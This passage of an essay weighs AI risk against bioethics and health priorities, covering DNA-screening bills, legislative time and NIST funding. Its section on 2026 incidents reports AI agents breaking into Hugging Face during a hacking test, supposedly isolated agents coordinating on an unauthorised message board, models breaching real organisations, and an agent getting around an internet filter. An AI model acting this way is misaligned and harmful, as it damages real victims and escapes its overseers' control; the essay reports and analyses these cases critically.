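No published count seems to show whether bioethics or health legislation lost time to AI in California or Europe. A researcher could compare how many health bills unrelated to AI got a committee hearing in 2022 and in 2026, and ask committee staff why the others didn't. Any loss might have little to do with existential risk. Bills on clinical AI are more likely than bills on existential risk to take time from bills on hospitals and nursing homes, because they go before many of the same legislators.

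Congress has not yet passed a law on the problem that AI and biomedicine share. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, and the House has a similar bill. Both have bipartisan support, and large suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole American market. In November NTI was still asking Congress to merge the bills so that they could pass in the next Congress.

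### The incidents of 2026

Critics had long objected that AI risk was speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

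There were other cases. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot.

After this, it is no longer speculative that AI systems may take harmful actions that their makers didn't intend and don't notice at first. The systems exist, the victims were real and the companies have published accounts of what happened. This danger would pass Nordmann's test of a credible future more easily than most of the technologies he discussed. It also belongs on Kaltheuner's list of known problems, since breaking into a company's network is a present harm. Gebru's point about accountability applies too, because OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, and so is answerable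 for the break-in.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them, which is far from causing human extinction. Arguing that agents will seize power because they have broken into a server treats a possibility as a fact, a mistake Nordmann described in 2007. Anyone who draws that conclusion has to defend each step in between.

The effect on a careful estimate can be small. Suppose someone thought before July that there was a 1 in 2 chance that advanced agents would act against their makers' wishes on a large scale, a 1 in 10 chance that people would then fail to contain them, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a failure would end in extinction. Her estimate of the overall risk would be 1 in 200. If the incidents persuade her that the first step is certain, it rises to 1 in 100. It can rise further only if they also change her mind about the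 other steps. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which might raise her estimate of the chance that containment fails, but it was then able to contain them, which might lower it.

The incidents provide even less evidence about biological risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. Breaking into a computer requires only another computer, whereas the participants in the trial had to keep cells alive for days.

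They also have no bearing on how AI risk compares with other priorities. A donor who now takes AI risk more seriously still doesn't know how much her $10 million would reduce it. Someone who dismissed AI risk only because it was speculative now needs a different reason, but Srinivasan and Farmer never relied on that one.

### What parallel work costs

Critics can accept this evidence of cooperation and still reply that two programmes need two sets of staff, two budgets and twice the legislative time. The Hong trial, for example, cost $1.9 million and needed four people's dedicated work for more than a year, according to METR. At $5,000 a life, the same money would have saved about 380 people from malaria. The trial's funders would probably not have bought bed nets, and a member of its team thinks the main obstacle is finding good people, particularly those who can organise such a study, rather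 than money. He would like to see a trial roughly every six months, and anyone capable of running one could also run a trial of a vaccine or a treatment.

The new American screening policy has a similar problem. It depends on NIST to write the standards, test the software and keep the list of dangerous sequences, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 quotes, says that NIST must do a lot in a short time and may not get the money. NIST also houses the American government's centre for testing AI models, so if funding is short, it might have to choose between testing models and checking DNA suppliers.

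Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to add heavily to the work of biosafety officers at universities and other institutions. Unless these institutions hire more staff, the officers will have less time to inspect laboratories. SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut back some oversight and funding for biological defence and left important posts unfilled. The United States has had no national bioethics commission since 2017, which leaves no obvious federal body to consider how the ethics of AI and of biology should fit together.

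AI funding hasn't obviously caused any of these shortages, but because of them a government can announce parallel work and then fail to staff half of it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, supports screening but calls it only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one.
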